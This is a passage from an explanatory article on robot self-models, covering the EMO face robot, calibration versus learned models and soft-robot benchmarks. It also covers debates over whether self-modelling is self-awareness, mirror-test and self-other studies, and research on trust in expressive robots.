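However, a model can produce good pictures of a robot and still misplace its parts. Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, compared two models of a simulated arm that differed only in where they placed the joint axes. The two models produced almost equally good pictures, but the one that had learned the axes from pictures misplaced the hand by 34.2 mm on average, while the one that had learned them from measured hand positions misplaced it by 2.5 mm. Symmetry is one cause of such errors. A smooth cylinder looks the same as it spins around its own axis, so pictures of it contain almost no information about the joint.

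This is a serious problem for an arm, which has to reach a particular place. It matters less for EMO because the goal is a certain appearance, so if two motor positions really do produce the same face from every side, EMO can use either one.

Other recent models separate the parts of a robot that change from those that don't. In *Know Your Body* (2026), a robot that changes its grip on a tool discards what it stored about how the tool was attached but keeps its model of the finger. EMO's network has no such division, because it learned the motors, linkages and skin together.

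MIT's Neural Jacobian Fields are the closest of the newer methods to EMO's problem, because they work on soft robots. A Jacobian states how much a point moves for a small change in each motor command:

Δx ≈ J(x)·Δu

Here Δu is the change in the commands, Δx is the resulting movement of the point x, and J(x) is what the network learns. Suppose J(x) predicts that a point on the lower lip drops 20 mm per unit of jaw command (an invented figure). Changing the command by 0.1 should then lower the point by 2 mm, and to raise it by 1 mm the software should change the command by −0.05. The same model can therefore both predict the movement a command will cause and find the command for a desired movement, at least when the movements are small.

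According to MIT EECS's *Robot, know thyself*, the robot makes random movements in front of several cameras during training. Afterwards it needs only one camera, which watches it work while the software corrects its commands about 12 times a second. The team tested the method on a soft air-driven hand, a rigid hand, a 3D-printed arm and a rotating platform without sensors. The method must be retrained for each new robot and cannot sense touch or force.

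Corrections like these could compensate for stretched skin, which EMO's system can't do. But at 12 a second, they come 83 milliseconds apart, and the lips may have only about 40 milliseconds to close for a consonant. On a talking face, the method would be more useful for adjusting commands between sentences than for correcting the lips during a single *m* sound.

### What an engineer's model does better

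The trigonometry for a simple rigid arm fits on one line. If two links have lengths L₁ and L₂, and the joints turn by θ₁ and θ₂, the hand's horizontal position is

x = L₁cos θ₁ + L₂cos(θ₁ + θ₂)

With links of 30 and 20 cm and angles of 0 and 90 degrees, x is 30 cm. The formula needs no random movements and works equally well for poses the robot has never tried. The main tests of the lab's 2022 arm compared its self-model with random choices, recorded poses and another network, so they don't show whether the self-model could beat the manufacturer's own description of the arm.

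If the real arm differs slightly from the drawings, ordinary calibration can correct the formula. Engineers measure the hand in a few poses and adjust the lengths and joint axes to fit. Chen and Tan's simulated seven-joint arm had 34 unknown values. Each measured pose supplies six numbers, three for position and three for rotation, so at least six poses are needed. In their test, four poses gave unstable results and eight brought the error below a millimetre. The single-camera method, by comparison, was trained on thousands of pictures.

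Their own model is a compromise between learning and calibration. It describes each joint by a screw axis, a line in space that a part turns around or slides along. It gets the robot's appearance from pictures and the measurements for the axes from a marker on the hand. On a real six-joint arm, its median error in predicting the hand's position was 6.4 mm, compared with 11.7 mm for a calibrated standard model. But when the arm had to reach targets without feedback, the standard model was more accurate, with an error of 4.8 mm compared with 6.0 mm on the 12 targets that both could reach. The learned model found usable poses for two more of the 15 targets.

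Engineers' models can also include weight and force, which a model of shape leaves out. *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026) describes a humanoid with 29 degrees of freedom that used a learned model of the space its body fills to copy people's poses. The robot had to be held up while it did this because the model didn't include balance.

The main drawback of an engineer's model is that someone has to make it and keep it up to date. Lipson says in Columbia Engineering's release on the single-camera arm that a learned simulation saves this work and can change with the robot "as it undergoes wear, damage, and adaptation". This is a good argument for a robot that works far from a repair shop, but a weaker one for a factory arm that a technician can recalibrate with eight measurements.

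The engineer's advantage also shrinks when the robot's body is soft. *BendGS* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared several models on continuum robots, which are flexible arms that bend along their whole length when motors pull on tendons. The table shows each model's error in predicting the position of the arm's tip.

| Method | Simulated robot | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| BendGS | 1.5 | 3.8 |
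| Assuming the arm stays where it is | 22.6 | 4.5 |
| Neural Jacobian Fields, adapted | 12.8 | 12.1 |
| Five-camera model (2022) | 4.2 | 35.8 |
| Engineering formula for a smooth curve | 11.1 | 45.9 |
| Single-camera model (2025) | 22.7 | 133.7 |

The engineering formula assumes that each section bends in a perfect arc. It did worse than the 2022 self-model on both robots, though better than the single-camera model, which the lab had designed for rigid arms. BendGS and Neural Jacobian Fields had an advantage because they started from pictures of the arm's current shape, while the formula and the two Columbia models were given only the command.

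BendGS's result on the real robot is also less impressive than it looks. Each movement was so small that assuming no movement gave almost as low an error as BendGS did for the tip, and a lower error for the shape of the whole arm. Friction and the arm's previous shape affect how a real tendon-driven arm bends, and both effects are hard to put into a formula or learn from pictures.

EMO's face has the same difficulty with soft material. But its mouth moves within a few centimetres and always in front of the same skull, so 20,000 pictures can cover far more of its movements than they could for an arm that bends freely through a room.

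## Whether a self-model is a form of self-awareness

Hod Lipson sees robots that model their own bodies as a step toward self-aware machines. "Self-modeling is a primitive form of self-awareness," he told Columbia Engineering in 2022, when the lab presented its five-camera arm. He called the arm's version "trivial compared to that of humans, but you have to start somewhere".

His reason is that a robot, animal or person with an accurate self-model functions better in the world, makes better decisions and has an evolutionary advantage. Boyuan Chen, who led the study, compared the model to the way people can close their eyes, imagine stretching out an arm and know roughly what space their body would fill. Chen calls this a "notion of self".

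### The argument and the objections

The argument needs three premises: self-models are useful, the human sense of self is at least partly a model of this kind, and human self-awareness differs from a robot's only in degree.

The lab's experiments support the premise that a self-model is useful, since the arm used its model to avoid a block and diagnose a dead motor. But a useful model isn't necessarily a form of awareness. The trigonometric formula for a two-link arm also predicts where the hand will go, and people don't consider the formula self-aware. Lipson could reply that the robot learned its model from experience, but he would then need to explain why a learned prediction involves awareness when a calculated one doesn't.

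The comparison with people is better supported. *Understanding the Sense of Self through Robotics* (Prescott, Vogeley and Wykowska, 2024) describes the human self as a cluster of systems that predict what happens to the body. Its most basic part, the "minimal self", is the sense that this body is mine and that I cause its movements. It requires no ability to think about oneself, and infants seem to have it by two or three months.

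A model of the body's shape leaves out much of even this minimal self. People sense what goes on inside their bodies, and their skin marks the boundary between body and world. Prescott and colleagues say robots have little of either. EMO's network receives only pictures and motor commands. Older children and adults also have memories, a life story and an understanding that other people are selves too.

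The psychologist William James distinguished the self as subject ("I") from the self as object ("me"). A self-model describes the "me", and it can be perfectly accurate without showing that there is an "I" to whom the body belongs.

Researchers disagree most about whether the difference is one of degree. Blanke and Metzinger propose three conditions for the simplest experience of being a self: identifying with the body as a whole, having a location in space and time, and having a viewpoint that originates in the body. Prescott and colleagues think robotics is well on the way to meeting these conditions. Critics from the "enactivist" school, who tie the mind to the activity of a living body, require more. They argue that a living thing constantly maintains itself and resists decay, while a robot doesn't, however well it predicts its movements. Prescott and colleagues concede that adding emotions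 to a robot's software probably wouldn't satisfy these critics, who object to robots in general and aren't replying to Lipson.

Part of the disagreement is about words. In *Scaffolded acquisition of a robot self–world distinction*, Manneschi, Jimenez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) simulated a humanoid lying on its back like a baby in a cot, waving its arms under a rotating mobile. The software used joint readings and camera images to learn which parts of the image were its own body, and then learned to predict how they would move. This goes beyond what the lab's arm did, because the arm was the only moving thing its cameras recorded. Yet Manneschi and colleagues call their system "still essentially anoetic", meaning it separates self from world without any self-awareness. They reserve "noetic" for a self that can think about itself, and "autonoetic" for one that experiences itself as existing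 across time.

Lipson uses "self-awareness" for an ability that other researchers say is not self-awareness. They agree on the facts, since he doesn't claim that his robots reflect on themselves. But most people who hear "self-awareness" will think of reflection, so "self-model" is the safer term.

### Three separate abilities

Discussions of robot self-awareness often run together three abilities that a robot can have separately:

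- **Predicting or controlling one's own body.** The software has to connect commands with their results. EMO does this for its mouth.
- **Telling one's own movement from another's.** Several bodies are in view, and the software has to work out which one is the robot's.
- **Recognizing oneself in a mirror.** The software has to treat an image in front of the robot as a picture of the robot's own body, and use it to learn something about that body.

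EMO's training pictures showed only EMO, so its software never had to distinguish EMO's face from any other. The network would still return motor commands if given a video of another robot's face. The EMO paper reports no test of whether the robot can tell itself from others or recognize itself in a mirror, and using a mirror to collect training pictures would not count as such a test.

### Finding one's own body among others

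In *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, a humanoid robot had to pick itself out of a scene with two bodies. The robot, a Unitree G1, has sensors that measure its 29 joint angles. A fixed camera about two metres away films the scene, and standard software cuts out the silhouette of each body. One network turns the joint angles and the direction the robot is facing into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each silhouette. The system picks the silhouette whose numbers are most similar to those for the joints and direction as the robot's.

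Nobody tells the networks which silhouette is right. During training, the software instead combines both silhouettes into one description of the frame, giving more weight to the one that fits the joint readings better:

weight of silhouette 1 = exp(s₁/τ) / (exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two similarities, and τ is a constant set to 0.003. Because τ is small, similarities of 0.80 and 0.79 give weights of about 97% and 3%. Training rewards the networks when the joint readings match the description of the same frame better than the descriptions of the other 31 frames in a batch. A bystander's silhouette doesn't follow the robot's joints, so the networks can improve their score only by giving more weight to the robot's silhouette.

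The method chose correctly in 99.7% of real frames with a person and 99.5% of simulated frames with two identical robots, where guessing would give 50%. Two general-purpose AI models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored between 43% and 63% when given the same scenes and joint angles. The test with identical robots matters more, because a network could tell a robot from a person by its outline alone.

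The task was still fairly easy. The robot was always one of exactly two candidates, and the test with identical robots took place only in simulation. The software also judges each frame separately, so it couldn't tell two identical robots apart when both held the same pose and faced the same way.

The study also shows why a robot around other bodies needs this ability before it can learn a self-model. The team trained a model of the robot's shape on the chosen silhouettes, and its overlap with the true silhouette was 0.90, where 1 is perfect. When they deliberately replaced half of the silhouettes with the other body's, the overlap fell to 0.11.

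### The mirror test

Researchers devised the best-known test of self-recognition in the early 1970s, separately for chimpanzees and infants. An experimenter secretly marks the subject's face where only a mirror will show it, then watches the subject in front of a mirror. In the infant version, the mother dabs rouge beside the child's nose. In the original chimpanzee version, researchers dyed a brow ridge and the opposite ear while the animal was unconscious. Touching the mark is the clearest way to pass. Chimpanzee researchers also check that the animal touches it more often with the mirror than without.

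Children pass the mirror test at about 20 months. Chimpanzees, orangutans, bottlenose dolphins, Asian elephants and magpies have also passed. But a pass may not show self-awareness, because an animal might take the reflection for another animal with a mark, then check its own face in case it has one too. The primatologist Frans de Waal objects to using the test to divide species into those with self-awareness and those without. He argues that self-awareness comes in degrees, and Lipson argues the same for robots.

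In *Robot in the mirror*, Hoffmann, Wang and colleagues (2020) divided the mirror test into three steps: recognizing the reflection as oneself, noticing the mark and reaching for it. They then built a system that let Nao, a small humanoid robot, touch a mark on its face.

To notice the mark, a network learned from 800 pictures of the robot's reflection to draw its face for any position of the head. The software subtracts the drawing from the actual reflection. Some parts of the face, such as the eyes, never match well, so the software corrects each pixel for its usual error:

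surprise = (error − usual error) / variance of the error

Suppose a sticker changes a pixel on the forehead, producing an error of 30 where the usual error is 5 and the variance is 10. Subtracting the usual error and dividing by the variance gives a surprise of 2.5. A pixel near the eye with the same error, but a usual error of 20 and a variance of 100, has a surprise of only 0.1. (These numbers are invented.) Without this correction, many parts of the face stood out and the software couldn't isolate the mark.

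To train the robot to reach, people moved its arm and head by hand into poses where it touched different parts of its face. A small network learned which joint angles went with each position of the mark in the mirror image. The robot then reached for sticky notes of several colors and sizes, and after retraining, so did a second Nao with a different face. Hoffmann and colleagues show examples but give no success rate for the real robots.

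The researchers assumed the remaining step, that the robot knows the reflection is its own. They write that rewarding an animal for touching the mark could teach it to pass the test without recognizing itself. The same objection applies to their robot, and they acknowledge that they engineered some of the steps. Touching the mark is therefore weak evidence of self-recognition unless we also know how the subject came to do it.

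*Building a robotic self* (Butz, Hafner and Lanillos, 2026) describes another robot that came closer to the missing step. It learned to predict how its image would move when it moved. In front of a mirror, its predictions were accurate, so the software identified the image as the robot. When the robot faced people or other robots, the software gave a much lower probability that it was seeing itself. Combining this method with Nao's might produce a robot that carries out all three steps.

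Even that wouldn't settle whether the robot experiences anything. Butz and colleagues set subjective experience aside and ask two narrower questions, "is this my body?" and "did I do it?" Their example is the rubber-hand illusion, in which an experimenter strokes a person's hidden hand and a visible rubber hand at the same time. The person begins to feel that the rubber hand is their own and misjudges where their real hand is. A robot that combined touch, vision and joint readings made a similar error in locating its hand. People can also describe how the illusion feels, but the robot's data contain only the shift in the hand's estimated position.

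Butz and colleagues also propose a test in which a robot benefits from knowing its own body. A screen shows three arms, two of them fake, and a hammer appears over one. The robot should move a finger to find out which arm is its own, then pull that arm away only if the hammer is above it. Engineers could train a robot for this test too, but the robot would at least have to use what it found out to decide whether to move its arm.

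### A stable "self" inside a network

The lab has also looked for a self in a network not designed to contain one. In *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026) define the self as the part of a robot's controller that changes least as the robot learns new skills. They reason that a robot's body stays the same while its skills change.

The team simulated a four-legged robot with eight motorized joints. A single network learned to make it walk, then turn on the spot, then hop, and repeated this cycle 50 times. They ran the experiment ten times from different random starting points. As controls, eight other networks practised only walking for the same number of rounds, and others practised only turning or only hopping.

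The researchers then gave the networks the same set of situations and recorded which artificial neurons were active together. They called the largest group the "self" and the rest the "task" part. On average, the "self" group changed 16.9 percentage points less than the rest when the robot switched skills. It grew to about 80 of the 150 neurons in the network's first layer and about 30 of 150 in the second. In the networks trained only to walk, the largest group stayed small and was hardly more stable than the rest, especially in the first layer.

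A six-legged robot showed the same pattern, as did a robot arm that switched between tasks such as hammering and closing a window. But Jhunjhunwala and colleagues report single-task controls only for the four-legged robot, so the results from the other two don't show that task variety caused the stable group.

The team also tested whether the "self" neurons affect the robot's performance. Freezing them while the robot learned a new skill did less harm than freezing the same number of "task" neurons, while scrambling them did more harm than scrambling "task" neurons. The effects were small, with median differences of 1.6% for freezing and 0.6% for scrambling. When the team resampled the data, the direction held in 93% of samples for freezing and 91% for scrambling, a little short of the usual 95% standard. A second, rank-based analysis put the confidence above 99%.

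There is good evidence for a stable, shared group of neurons, at least in the four-legged robot. Calling this group a "self" is harder to justify, because the body wasn't the only thing that stayed the same. The simulated robot always moved on the same flat floor, with the same friction and gravity, and the group might represent those. One could test this by changing the body and the surroundings separately. If the group represents the body, longer legs should change it more than a slippery floor does.

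Jhunjhunwala and colleagues say they claim only "continuity through change", not consciousness, and they cite John Locke's description of a person as "the same thinking thing in different times and places". Locke's full sentence also requires that the person "can consider itself as itself", which the experiment doesn't test.

Nobody has looked for such a group in EMO's lip network. The network might not have a self by this definition, because it learned a single skill, like the networks that learned only to walk.

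### A face that sings about feelings

EMO's public image suggests much more than a network that moves lips. The Creative Machines Lab has released an AI-generated album, *hello world_*, and says EMO sings on it "about its experiences as a new robot". In the song whose lyrics appear on the lab's page, the singer wants to "feel emotionally", says of desire "I wanna be aware of it", and asks "Why won't you believe me?"

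EMO's self-model can't have produced these lyrics, because it only finds motor commands for lip shapes, whatever the words mean. The lab credits "the AI" with composing the songs but doesn't name the program or describe any link between it and EMO's cameras, motors or self-model. Programs that learn from human writing can produce lines about longing because people write such lines. EMO singing the lyrics is no better evidence of an inner life than the same lyrics printed on a page.

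Prescott and colleagues describe how a robot's humanlike looks and behavior can lead people to explain its actions in terms of beliefs and wishes, although it has no true mental states. When a robot's lips don't match its words, viewers remember that the voice comes from a speaker. The better EMO's lips fit the words, the easier it is to forget that separate programs produce the words and the movement.

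Hu and colleagues warn about emotional manipulation and overtrust. A company could use a seemingly caring face to keep a lonely person talking or to sell them something. People might also accept bad advice because the robot giving it seems attentive. But Prescott and colleagues cite evidence that assistive robots can reduce loneliness and anxiety, so some attachment may do people good. Lipson said in 2022 that "we have to go slowly and carefully" to get the benefits while limiting the risks.

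The philosopher Thomas Metzinger worries instead that robots with subjective experience could suffer. Nothing in EMO's design or tests suggests that it has such experience, so people's misplaced attachment to it is the more immediate concern.

### When an expressive robot makes mistakes

Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, found signs that people are less tolerant of mistakes from a charming robot. Fifty men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, a commercial humanoid that a hidden operator controlled from a script. For half of them, Pepper made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said things like "uh-huh". For the others, it said the same things in conversation but stayed still.

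In Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, the men chatted with Pepper, chose survival items for a desert island and ranked paintings. Pepper argued for different choices and, after two rounds without errors, began to interrupt, make irrelevant remarks and defend its choices with bad logic. The team measured the men's brain activity with a sensor on the forehead, tested their saliva for the hormone oxytocin, asked them about trust and counted how often they took Pepper's advice.

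Trust fell sharply for both versions of Pepper, and the robot's influence on decisions fell by more than half. When the expressive Pepper made errors, activity also rose in brain regions that people use to reason about other minds, which didn't happen with the motionless one. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026), in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, report that the higher a man's oxytocin was during the expressive robot's errors, the less he trusted it. Oxytocin is known as a bonding hormone, but the researchers think it acted here as a signal to be on guard.

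All the participants were men, and the chain from brain activity through oxytocin to lower trust comes from exploratory analyses. In the main experiment the errors always came last, so tiredness or boredom could have contributed. Topoglu and colleagues found only small support for the pattern when they varied the order. Pepper's expressiveness came from gestures, gaze and short spoken responses, not from a soft face with moving lips. Its errors were rude or illogical, so the study can't show how people would react if EMO failed to close its lips for a *b*.

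We also learn little about overtrust from the study, because Pepper's errors were easy to notice. A robot whose mistakes sound reasonable is more dangerous. Someone who asks a fluent, friendly EMO about a medicine may be unable to tell that the answer is wrong, and so have no reason to become wary. George Mason University's *When robot breaks your trust your brain knows it* includes the advice that trust in such robots "must be calibrated rather than simply maximized". Researchers could test whether a realistic face makes trust harder to calibrate by having EMO give the same plausible but wrong answers with its lips moving and with its face still, and counting how often people believe them in each case.
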